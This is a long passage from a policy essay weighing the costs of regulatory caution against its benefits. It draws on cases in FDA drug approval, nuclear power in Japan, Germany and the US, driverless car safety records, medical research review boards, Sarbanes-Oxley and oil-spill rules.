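| One tenth as large | 1% | 18% |

In this example, the usual standard is right only if approving a useless drug does three times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That ratio may be reasonable for a mild illness with good treatments, but it is hard to defend for a disease that soon kills nearly everyone who has it.

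Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat also let trial size vary, since every extra patient adds cost and delay. For pancreatic cancer, which has few effective treatments, the best α was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, roughly ten times the usual figure. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, so the usual standard was too lenient.

An agency driven only by fear of harmful approvals would be too strict about every disease. The mixed result looks more like the effect of applying one statistical convention to very different illnesses. But the FDA sometimes approves drugs for grave diseases on early or indirect evidence, as it did with Aduhelm, so its real standard for pancreatic cancer may be looser than 2.5 percent.

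The calculation also assumes that the approval standard does not affect which drugs firms submit. Carpenter and Ting's work suggests that firms would respond to a 25 percent standard by submitting weaker candidates. If only one drug in ten worked instead of one in two, the best standard would be much stricter.

### Pressure from both sides in 2025 and 2026

Families of patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys, are among the best organised in medicine. In 2016 the FDA considered eteplirsen, a Duchenne drug from the company Sarepta. Its main study was small and compared the boys with past patients instead of a placebo group. The agency's advisers voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the studies were not well controlled. The FDA approved the drug that September, after a senior official overruled the reviewers, yet Cohrssen and Miller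 present the case as a typical mistaken refusal.

In 2025 the FDA faced a harder case involving the same disease. By July, three patients who had received Sarepta's gene therapies had died of liver failure, two of them teenagers treated with Elevidys, its product for Duchenne. The FDA asked the company to stop all shipments. Families and political commentators protested, and ten days later the agency said treatment could resume for boys who could still walk. Vinay Prasad, the official in charge, left his post that week and returned within two weeks. In November the FDA added a black box warning and limited Elevidys to patients who can walk.

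Both teenagers had already lost the ability to walk, so there was a medical reason to draw the line there. A cautious regulator facing no protesters might have reached the same compromise, though probably not in ten days. Friedman's theory predicts that regulators will give more weight to the deaths of identifiable people than to benefits for people still waiting, but in this case the people waiting were identifiable too.

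In early 2026 Prasad refused to review Moderna's application for a flu vaccine, against the written advice of a senior colleague. BioSpace's *Makary, Prasad Under Fire as FDA Turmoil Reaches President Trump* reports that, after the FDA commissioner discussed the matter with the president, the agency quickly arranged a meeting with Moderna, accepted an amended application and promised a decision by 5 August. The refusal hurt the officials responsible almost at once, but the pressure came from a large company, the press and the White House, and a small firm with an obscure drug could not count on such support.

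Four months later the FDA itself published a criticism of a refusal. BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg's role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026) reports that Michael Davis, the acting head of the agency's drug centre, issued a memo about how his predecessor had blocked approval of Tzield, a diabetes drug. According to the memo, she had repeatedly overruled career scientists and failed to document the evidence for her decisions. This criticism didn't depend on knowing how patients would have fared with the drug. Davis was holding her to process accountability for a refusal, a kind of decision that Schmidt, in 1974, could not recall Congress ever having examined.

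## Estimates of what caution costs: nuclear power and driverless cars

Peltzman could only guess at the medicines that nobody developed after 1962. Researchers who study closed nuclear plants or delayed driverless cars have an easier task, because the technology already exists and they can measure what people use in its place. They still need a counterfactual, which is an account of what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way. For a ban, the calculation is roughly:

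net cost of the ban = harm and expense of the substitute − harm and expense the banned technology would have caused.

The harm from keeping an older technology in use can be estimated from the output of a coal plant or the crash record of human drivers. The harm the newer technology would cause is harder to estimate if its main danger is a rare catastrophe, because even decades without one are little evidence of safety.

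### Cold homes in Japan

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Japan's other reactors went offline one after another, and most stayed shut for years. Utilities burned fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people used less electricity in response, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result.

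Their working paper puts the toll at about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold 28 percent of the population. If the rest of the country reacted the same way, the national toll would be about 4,600. The estimate multiplies the shutdown's effect on prices by the effect of prices on electricity use and the effect of electricity use on deaths. If each effect were 20 percent too high, the total would be 73 percent too high.

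According to the 2019 abstract, the shutdown contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. The economists' figure for the accident was 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. The abstract of the version they later published omits this comparison, which is the wrong one for judging the decision because closing the other reactors could not have saved anyone who died in the evacuation. The deaths from the shutdown should instead be compared with the deaths future accidents would have caused if the reactors had kept running. In 2011 nobody knew how many other plants were as badly protected against tsunamis as Fukushima. Closing them for a few months to find out could have been sensible even if keeping them closed for years was not.

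The deaths also depended on how Japan handled the shutdown. Because higher prices caused the deaths, the government could have prevented some of them by helping households pay for heating while the reactors stayed closed.

### Coal in Germany

The Fukushima accident revived an old political fight in Germany, though it revealed little about the safety of German reactors. Around 2000 a government that included the Green Party had planned to close every reactor by 2022. Angela Merkel's government then extended the deadline into the 2030s. After the accident, an estimated 250,000 people protested across the country. The government took eight older reactors offline, and by May 2011 it had returned to the 2022 deadline.

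Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of the reactor closures between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine-learning algorithm to predict each power plant's hourly output from conditions such as demand, fuel prices and weather. They then ran it with and without the closed reactors and found that coal plants and net imports replaced most of the lost electricity. Finally, they estimated how much extra pollution people near each plant had breathed, how many had died from it, and the monetary value of those deaths.

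A simple comparison of Germany before and after the closures would not show this cost. Between 2010 and 2017, coal plants' output stayed roughly constant, wholesale electricity prices fell by about 40 percent, and net electricity exports rose almost tenfold, while renewable capacity more than doubled. The study implies that if the reactors had kept running, Germany would have burned less coal and had even lower prices.

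Estimates of the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out fell as the paper was revised. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reported an early draft that put the total at $12.2 billion a year. This included $8.7 billion for air pollution, or about $7.9 million per death. Halving the value placed on each death would cut the total by more than $4 billion. The abstract of the published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022), gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. The low end is less than a third of the draft figure.

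According to the published abstract, policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years and had two accidents with very large releases of radiation, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one such accident every 700 years. If each accident cost €500 billion, closing the ten reactors would save an average of about €0.7 billion a year. For the closures to be worthwhile even at the low estimate of €3 billion a year, an accident would have to cost about €2.1 trillion.

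Two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, and German reactors may have been safer or more dangerous than average. The calculation also leaves out the cost of nuclear waste and any value people place on living without the fear of an accident. But the result would change only if the accident risk were several times the historical rate or an accident were far more expensive.

The choice of counterfactual matters more. The study compares the closures with a Germany that kept the reactors running, but some of them would have closed during the 2010s anyway under the plan from around 2000. If that plan was the real alternative, the cost of the 2011 decision is smaller. Losing the reactors may also have pushed Germany to build wind and solar power faster. *Out of phase* (Deschenes et al., 2022) reports that coal and imports still filled most of the gap after accounting for faster investment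 in renewables.

In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of German residents supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that many remembered the fear after Chernobyl, while nobody can trace a death from air pollution to a particular power plant. But the opposition to nuclear power goes back to the 1970s, and the Fukushima accident gave it the chance to win, as happened with Kefauver's drug bill.

### Why American reactors became expensive

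The German and Japanese studies look at reactors that already existed. Rules can also make new reactors too expensive to build, and critics of American regulation say this happened in the United States. New construction stopped for a long time after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. To estimate how much the rules cost, a researcher has to separate their effect from everything else that made reactors expensive.

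Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined 107 American plants. The average construction cost more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even within the four most common standard designs, so pooling different designs doesn't explain the increase. For three of those four designs, the first plant was the cheapest.

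Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the cost of one type of nuclear plant into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the cost increase came from indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. Both sides of the argument about regulation use this figure. IFP, a think tank, says increasing regulation made plants more burdensome to build and drove up the cost of labour. A 1988 government database that Eash-Gates and colleagues quote partly supports this view. It lists a proliferation of safety rules as a cause, but also the industry's reaction to them, rework, inflexible quality checks and low morale.

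Eash-Gates and colleagues studied why the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radiation in during an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 percent of the increase to on-site safety work, such as regulators' inspections that slowed construction. If the cost had exactly doubled from $100 million to $200 million, the building would still have cost $170 million without that part of the increase.

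The 30 percent figure applies only to the containment building, whose direct cost was 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987. The figure also probably understates the effect of safety rules on the building. Another 30 percent or so came from research and redesign, which served safety as well as other goals. For example, the newest design cools itself without an operator's help in an emergency and needs a steel shell five times as thick. The rest came largely from a decline in workers' productivity. Some of that decline may have been an indirect effect of the rules, but in a survey at six plants, workers blamed 27 percent of their unproductive time on missing materials and tools.

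The amount of concrete and steel that workers installed per hour dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident, which is consistent with a reaction to a visible failure. But costs had been rising before the accident. The study also doesn't estimate how many accidents the added precautions prevented, so even if safety rules caused the entire cost increase, it can't show whether they were worth the money.

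### An attempt to undo the caution

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses American reactors, to reform itself. POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) says the order gave the agency 18 months to rewrite its regulations. It also gave the agency 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 months to decide on keeping old ones running. The aim is to raise nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050.

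The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) says the new rules should balance safety concerns with the benefits of nuclear energy for the economy and national security. In terms of the expected-blame rule, the president was ordering the regulator to give lost benefits more weight. Technology companies had made those benefits easier to see, because they wanted electricity for AI data centres and could name the reactors they were waiting for.

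In May 2026 the NRC (2026) reported that it had completed five of 27 planned sets of rules and proposed seven more. It had also issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, approved the restart of the closed Palisades plant and renewed the licences of 18 reactors. One of the completed rules created a new route for licensing advanced reactors. Congress had required that rule in an earlier law, and the NRC finished it nearly two years early, so the order at most sped it up.

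In October the agency also finished a rule that lets companies reuse safety data from reactors tested by the Departments of Energy and Defense. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics feared this would bypass civilian review, and that the NRC added wording confirming that safety standards would stay the same. A rule published on 3 November sets strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents challenge a licence. The agency dropped a proposal to limit representation by people who aren't lawyers, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

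On 17 November the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a rule narrowing the work of its outside safety advisers to what the law requires and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) says the advisers would also lose the power to recommend a new rule and get a reply within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections.

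The most disputed proposal concerns radiation. For about 50 years, companies have had to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit. The executive order asked the NRC to reconsider this standard and the model behind it, in which any extra dose adds some risk of cancer. It also asked the agency to consider setting a dose below which radiation would count as safe. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the agency found no scientific support for such a threshold and kept the model, but in July 2026 proposed dropping the standard.

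The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the standard to telling motorists with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour to drive as slowly as is reasonably achievable. The standard is uncertain, as he suggests, because two inspectors can disagree about what is reasonable. But if the model is right, reducing exposure below the limit still prevents some cancers, and the useful question is how much each reduction costs. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, said in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that the change would remove companies' incentive to maintain protective practices.

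About 40 percent of Americans develop cancer at some point, so a small increase from a looser standard would be very hard to detect, and nobody could tell which patients it had harmed. In this case, the regulator can avoid blame by being lenient, because the harm from leniency is as hard to see as the benefits lost to caution.

### Independence and the next accident

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the 1970s to separate policing nuclear power from promoting it. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reports that Trump fired one of the five commissioners in June 2025 and required White House review of draft rules. More than a tenth of the staff left within a year. Three serving officials told the reporter that the agency made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Department of Energy.

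The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) blames the NRC's loss of independence mainly on the Supreme Court, which ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that Congress cannot stop the president from firing the heads of agencies like the NRC. The essay treats the executive orders as earlier pressure on an agency that is now less able to resist. It argues that accidents are now more likely unless others do more to prevent them, because companies have long relied on a cautious regulator and many have lost the habit of analysing risks themselves. It suggests that courts, Congress and insurers could make up for part of the loss, but it doesn't estimate how much the risk has risen.

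Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the NRC was never wholly independent and that this isn't necessarily a problem. Elected officials can correct an agency that ignores the benefits lost to caution. But a president who wants reactors quickly may also punish officials for well-founded doubts. Participants in the Center on Global Energy Policy's February 2026 discussion, *The importance of an independent nuclear safety regulator*, worried that support for nuclear power could fall if the public lost confidence in the regulator. An accident at a reactor that the NRC had approved under pressure would give opponents a stronger case than they had after Fukushima.

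White House control has also caused delays. NRC commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion power in May 2025, but it went to the White House in July and was still there in February 2026. The NRC had proposed the rule by May 2026.

Lyman calls the reform an experiment to test whether overregulation kept nuclear power from growing. He thinks cheap natural gas and a lack of financing matter more. The result will be hard to interpret because demand for electricity is also rising. If companies build many reactors, the reason could be either faster licensing or the needs of AI data centres. If they don't build them despite both, that would be stronger evidence that the rules were not the main obstacle.

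### 800 lives saved, 3,200 deaths to report

Nuclear regulators worry about rare disasters, whereas driverless cars have frequent, smaller accidents. Researchers can therefore measure the risk of driverless cars more directly, but there are also far more deaths that someone could be blamed for.

Suppose 40,000 people die on a country's roads each year, and driverless cars come to drive a tenth of the miles. With human drivers, about 4,000 people would have died over those miles. If the new cars are 20 percent safer, 3,200 die instead, and 800 people survive. Reporters can describe each of the 3,200 deaths and name the company involved, but none of the 800 survivors knows that a driverless car saved them.

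| How much safer the cars are | Lives saved each year | Deaths that still occur |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 3,600 |
| 20% | 800 | 3,200 |
| 75% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 3,600 | 400 |

In this case, unlike the drug official's, nobody doubts that the product does more good than harm, but an official could still face blame for thousands of deaths. Suppose the public blames her for every death involving a driverless car and gives her a fifth as much credit for every life saved. She would gain from allowing the cars only if they were at least 83 percent safer than human drivers.

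In practice, she wouldn't be blamed for all 3,200 deaths. Other drivers would be at fault for many of them, and the experiments on self-driving cars suggest that the manufacturer would get much of the remaining blame. The manufacturer therefore has its own reason to wait for a much safer car.

### The cost of waiting for better cars

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published *The Enemy of Good*, which used a model to compare allowing driverless cars on the road when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Nobody could know how quickly the cars would improve or how fast people would adopt them, so Kalra and Groves ran the comparison across hundreds of possible futures.

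Allowing driverless cars early saved more lives over about 15 years in nearly all of these futures. Over about 30 years it saved more lives in all of them, and in some the difference was more than half a million. Early cars save some lives immediately, and driving them on real roads can help engineers improve them sooner.

The illustration with 40,000 deaths suggests what could overturn this result. Suppose cars that are 20 percent safer are ready now, and cars that are 90 percent safer will be ready in ten years. If each kind would drive a tenth of the miles, allowing the first cars now saves 800 lives a year, or 8,000 by the time the better ones arrive. But suppose early crashes cause a backlash, the government bans all driverless cars, and the better ones arrive late. Each year of delay then means 3,600 deaths that the better cars would have prevented. A delay of a little over two years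 would cancel the gain.

So a regulator who wants to save as many lives as possible may have reason to worry about public anger, even if she considers it unfair. This argument only works if early crashes would hold the technology back. If nobody tested that assumption, it could excuse almost any delay, which is why the record of how governments have responded to actual crashes matters.

### What crash rates show

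News reports are a poor guide to how dangerous driverless cars are. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found 75 incidents involving driverless vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, covered by 565 reports, in a database drawn from the media. The database overrepresents high-profile cases and misses many minor ones. Researchers also can't estimate risk from a count of incidents unless they know how far the cars drove. If a fleet drives ten times as far and its crash rate per mile halves, it still has five times as many crashes.

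California has better data because companies testing driverless cars there must report both their collisions and their mileage. Researchers can then compare the cars' crash rate with that of human drivers in similar places.

The most detailed results come from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company published a comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In a separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 92 percent fewer claims for bodily injury.

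Waymo's employees took part in both studies, although outsiders can check the crash reports. The comparisons also depend on estimates of how many minor crashes human drivers never report. Waymo chooses where its cars drive, and its results are little guide to how another company's cars would perform or how safe driverless cars would be on icy roads. The average human driver is also a fairly low bar, since the average includes drunk drivers. It is the right comparison if people would otherwise drive themselves, but a sober professional driver would be harder to beat.

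Deaths are too rare for these studies to show whether driverless cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was safer than human drivers, who then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A government that required such proof before allowing the cars on public roads could never get it, because the proof depends on driving them there. The obvious solution is to allow limited trials first.

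### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but its software failed to identify her correctly, and the human safety driver was looking at a phone. Arizona's governor, who had courted Uber, suspended its testing in the state about a week later.

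Arizona's governor did not stop the other companies. Waymo launched a paid taxi service in the Phoenix suburbs, including parts of Tempe, that December. Federal investigators blamed the safety driver's inattention, Uber's weak safety practices and Arizona's lack of oversight. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber resumed limited testing in Pennsylvania at the end of 2018 and sold its driverless-car division two years later. The death badly damaged Uber's programme but did not lead to the general ban that an advocate of waiting might have feared.

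In the second case, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian in October 2023 and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The human driver fled. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver.

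The department said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise had not clearly told officials about the dragging. It later paid a $1.5 million federal penalty over incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. Punishing a company for hiding what it knew is process accountability, and it would have been fair even if the pedestrian had been unhurt. Waymo kept its permits, and in March 2024 California let it expand its paid service to Los Angeles. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024.

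General rules came more slowly and didn't always get stricter. In 2021 the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but it eased those requirements in 2025. California passed a law in 2024 that lets police issue notices when a driverless car breaks traffic rules, which had been difficult because there was no driver to ticket.

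Some later investigations started before anyone was hurt. In October 2025 the federal agency began examining Waymo after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo recalled its software that December. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the agency opened another investigation. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that its car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to less than 6. Using its own model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. Investigators would have to test that estimate before giving Waymo any credit for preventing a more serious injury.

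## Comparisons across industries: when a failure produces lasting rules

After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, Arizona suspended Uber's testing but let other companies continue theirs. This was a milder response than a regulatory ratchet would lead one to expect. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, describes the ratchet in *Who regulates the regulators?* (2023). In his account, something terrible happens and the government requires officials to review and approve an activity in advance. This works until something terrible happens despite the review. Everyone then decides that the reviewers were too lax, and the government makes the process stricter. Crawford argues that after a few rounds the regulation has gone too far.

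He explains this with the incentives the Friedmans described, and adds that the rules stay because repealing a safety rule looks like not caring about safety. A case can therefore count against the ratchet if the failure added no rules or if somebody later repealed the rules it added.

### Review boards for medical research

Crawford opens with the institutional review board, a committee that must approve most American research on human subjects before it starts. In the 1950s and 1960s doctors largely policed their own experiments. Chester Southam injected patients with cancer cells to see what would happen, and researchers at the Willowbrook school in New York deliberately gave hepatitis to children with mental disabilities. In 1966 James Shannon, the head of the National Institutes of Health, ordered outside review of federally funded research. In 1972 a news report revealed that government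 doctors had for decades left black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis. Two years later Congress wrote Shannon's system into law.

Simon Whitney, a physician who once sat on Stanford's institutional review board, thinks these boards worked tolerably well until 1998. His book *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) reached a wide audience through a review by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In Alexander's account, which Crawford repeats, a patient died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University in 1998. Members of Congress berated Gary Ellis, the official who oversaw the boards, and he shut down research at Johns Hopkins and a dozen or so other centres.

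The crackdown in this favourite example of a ratchet began with an audit, before two research participants died. Ellis began suspending research after a government inspector criticised the boards in June 1998, and he halted human research at Duke University's medical centre for four days in May 1999. Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial that September. Ellen Roche, the volunteer in the asthma study, died in June 2001, a year after Ellis had left the post. The two deaths brought more scrutiny, and Ellis's successor suspended federally funded research at Johns Hopkins in July 2001.

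Universities then protected themselves from blame. The staff of Northwestern University's board grew from two people in the late 1990s to 45 in 2007, and an anthropologist there wrote that the board's overriding goal was to keep federal officials from finding that the university had broken the rules. Those officials were in turn avoiding blame from Congress.

### What the boards cost

Alexander estimates that running the boards costs about $100 million a year, and that delays and paperwork cost researchers another $1.5 billion. He also guesses, with low confidence, that the delays kill between 10,000 and 100,000 Americans a year. Whitney could find only five people who had died unexpectedly as research subjects over a 25-year period. In a journal article, he describes the deaths from delay as "hidden in plain sight".

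Much of the case for such large numbers comes from one trial. In the 1980s ISIS-2 tested aspirin and streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, on people having heart attacks in 16 countries. British doctors could get consent by briefly mentioning the research, while American patients had to sign a form of about 1,750 words. Britain recruited about 6,000 patients and the United States about 400. Whitney and the law professor Carl Schneider estimated the effect of the delay with a formula that Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, examines:

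lives lost = eligible patients a month × fall in death rate × months of delay × rise in use of the treatment.

The estimate multiplies 19,633 American patients a month by a fall of 5.6 percentage points in the death rate, an eight-month delay and a 75-point rise in use. The result is about 6,600 lives lost (the published figure is 6,538, presumably from less rounded inputs). The length of the delay is the least certain input. Eight months assumes that America would otherwise have recruited as many patients a month as Britain. If it had matched Britain's rate per head of population, the delay would have been 20 months and the number of deaths about 16,000. The British investigators who first made the argument assumed six months, which gives about 4,900.

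Hunter objects that researchers owe patients a proper request for consent whether or not a board insists on it, so regulation isn't to blame for the whole delay. He also points out that ISIS-2 was an unusually successful trial, and that delaying a trial of a useless drug causes no deaths. Both are good reasons not to generalise from ISIS-2. His other objection, that the total amount of research hardly falls because researchers work on something else while they wait for approval, is weaker because each result still arrives later. If the results of every cancer trial arrive two months late, doctors are always treating patients with knowledge that is two months out of date.

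An Australian study used that reasoning. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and better treatment was saving about 360 more people each year, so a two-month delay led to about 60 deaths a year. The equivalent for the American population is roughly 850. Even Alexander's lowest guess is more than ten times as high, so delays in research on other diseases would have to account for the rest. The Australian figure also assumes that a board had delayed all the research behind the progress.

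Nobody knows how many people the boards protect. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, found that neither of the two federal agencies overseeing some 2,300 boards had assessed whether the boards were effective. One of the agencies aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. The five deaths Whitney cites could mean that the boards are unnecessary or that they are working, because deaths that a board prevents by rejecting a dangerous experiment can't be counted.

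Evidence about the burden is patchy too. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, found a clear problem only where several local boards had to review the same study. Researchers with bad experiences are also more likely to speak up. One reply that Astral Codex Ten later published came from a scientist at several leading institutions who had never had a board reject a study or demand more than trivial changes. Whitney himself reported that a friend in gene therapy found the boards no trouble.

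### Rules that loosened

In 2017 the government revised the main regulations on human research for the first time since 1991, and the new version took effect in 2019. It exempted more low-risk studies from review and ended yearly reviews of many others. It also required most American studies with several sites to use a single review board. This requirement addressed the one burden that Silberman and Kahn had clearly established.

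Stacey Kusterbeck reports that at just over 100 research sites run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, the number of exempt studies rose by 259 percent between 2016 and 2024, and the number needing continuing review fell by 44 percent. Three of five measures of how well the sites protected their subjects got worse, including failures to obtain consent. The rate of serious unexpected injuries caused by research did not change. Without a comparison group, it's hard to say whether the looser rules caused the lapses.

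The strictness that began in 1998 lasted about twenty years before the rules themselves became less strict. Federal oversight has shrunk since then. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the Trump administration disbanded the official advisory committee on human research in 2025 and cut the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) to about 10 staff, compared with about 40 when fully staffed. In 2026, OHRP announced further changes to reduce paperwork.

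One reversal came much sooner. Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins, was running a study in Michigan hospitals in which nurses reminded doctors to follow a safety checklist. The New Yorker reported that it was saving lives. Federal officials read the article, decided that the study lacked proper consent and stopped it. The surgeon Atul Gawande took the story to reporters and politicians, and the officials reversed their decision after about six months. Unlike in most cases, the public could see the harm in blocking the study because the magazine had already described its benefits.

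Crawford also finds a ratchet in the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, under which federal agencies must describe the environmental effects of their major actions. Early statements ran to fewer than ten typed pages. They grew without any disaster because opponents of projects sued over anything an agency had left out, and agencies wrote more after each defeat. Statements completed in 2020 took 4.8 years on average. In June 2023, a month after Crawford published his essay, Congress set page limits and deadlines for the statements, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to the agencies that write them.

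### Sarbanes-Oxley: a ratchet or a wave?

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted overstating its earnings by billions of dollars. A month later Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts. Only three members across both houses voted against it.

Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, compared four of the Act's requirements with research available to Congress at the time. The Act required independent directors on the committee that oversees a company's audit, barred auditors from selling certain other services to their clients, banned company loans to executives, and required chief executives to certify the accounts. Romano concluded that these provisions were ill-conceived. In *Quack Corporate Governance*, a shorter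 version for a Cato Institute magazine, she reports that no study had found any link between independent audit committees and company performance. In her account, reformers had promoted many of these ideas for years, and during the crisis Congress was in too much of a hurry to check them.

The older research can't show whether the mandates were useless. Before 2002 companies had some choice over who sat on their audit committees, and those that needed to prove themselves may have picked more independent directors, which would hide any benefit from independence. In *Criticizing the Critics*, Brown (2006) accepted that Congress had drafted the Act unevenly but thought it had improved how companies were run. He said nobody yet had the data to tell whether some provisions were worth their cost.

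In 2014 John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the evidence that the Act caused the improvement was weak. Compliance had been expensive, especially for small companies, but its cost had fallen. The studies disagreed about whether the Act had driven companies away from American stock markets. The review's verdict is much milder than Romano's, but it doesn't vindicate the Act.

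John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, answered Romano and other critics in 2012. He argued that investors are many and scattered, and each has little at stake, so in normal times they lose to the banks and companies that lobby against regulation. A crisis briefly reverses this. Reformers must pass what they can while the public is angry, because the industry will start weakening the new rules once attention fades. Coffee called this rise and fall of regulation a "regulatory sine curve". If he is right, a legislature that waited for calm and better evidence would usually pass nothing.

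Rules that tighten after each failure and then loosen (a wave) can look for decades like rules that only tighten (a ratchet). Suppose a failure every ten years adds 10 units of strictness, and lobbying removes 5 percent of the existing strictness each year. Strictness peaks at 10 after the first failure, 16 after the second, 20 after the third and 22 after the fourth. Someone who looked only at the aftermath of each failure would see strictness rise each time. Just before each new failure, though, strictness has dropped by about 40 percent from its last peak, and the peaks can never pass 25. Without lobbying, the peaks would rise by 10 with each failure, without limit. Distinguishing the two theories therefore requires measuring strictness in the years between failures.

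After 2002, Congress and the financial regulator trimmed Sarbanes-Oxley but left most of it in place. Its most expensive requirement was that an outside auditor check a company's internal controls. The regulator repeatedly postponed this requirement for the smallest listed companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010, in the same Dodd-Frank Act that tightened banking rules after the 2008 crisis. A 2012 law excused most newly listed companies for up to five years, and the regulator widened the exemption in 2020.

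Dodd-Frank fits Coffee's curve better. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets automatically faced the strictest supervision until 2018, when Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve partly blamed the looser approach in its review. Regulators proposed much higher capital requirements that July. Banks campaigned against them, and by September 2024 the Fed's head of supervision had offered to halve the increase for the largest banks.

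### Oil spills and reactor accidents

*Policy Shock* (2017), a collection edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares how rich democracies responded to offshore oil disasters, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses ranged from cosmetic measures that disguised inaction to stricter standards, new disclosure duties and reorganised agencies. Contributors attribute the differences to how much an event changed people's view of the risk, whose account of the cause prevailed, and which institutions already existed.

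The size of a disaster explains little about whether lasting rules follow. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled roughly 260,000 barrels of oil off Alaska. Congress had been arguing about oil-spill bills for about 14 years, and in 1990 it passed one that set new rules on liability and required double hulls on tankers. The Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 killed 11 workers and released well over ten times as much oil. The House passed a drilling-safety bill but the Senate did not, and Congress left the $75 million cap on a company's liability for damages unchanged. The Interior Department, however, split up the agency that had both collected revenue from drilling and policed it. In 2016 the department also issued stricter rules for controlling wells, some of which it relaxed in 2019.

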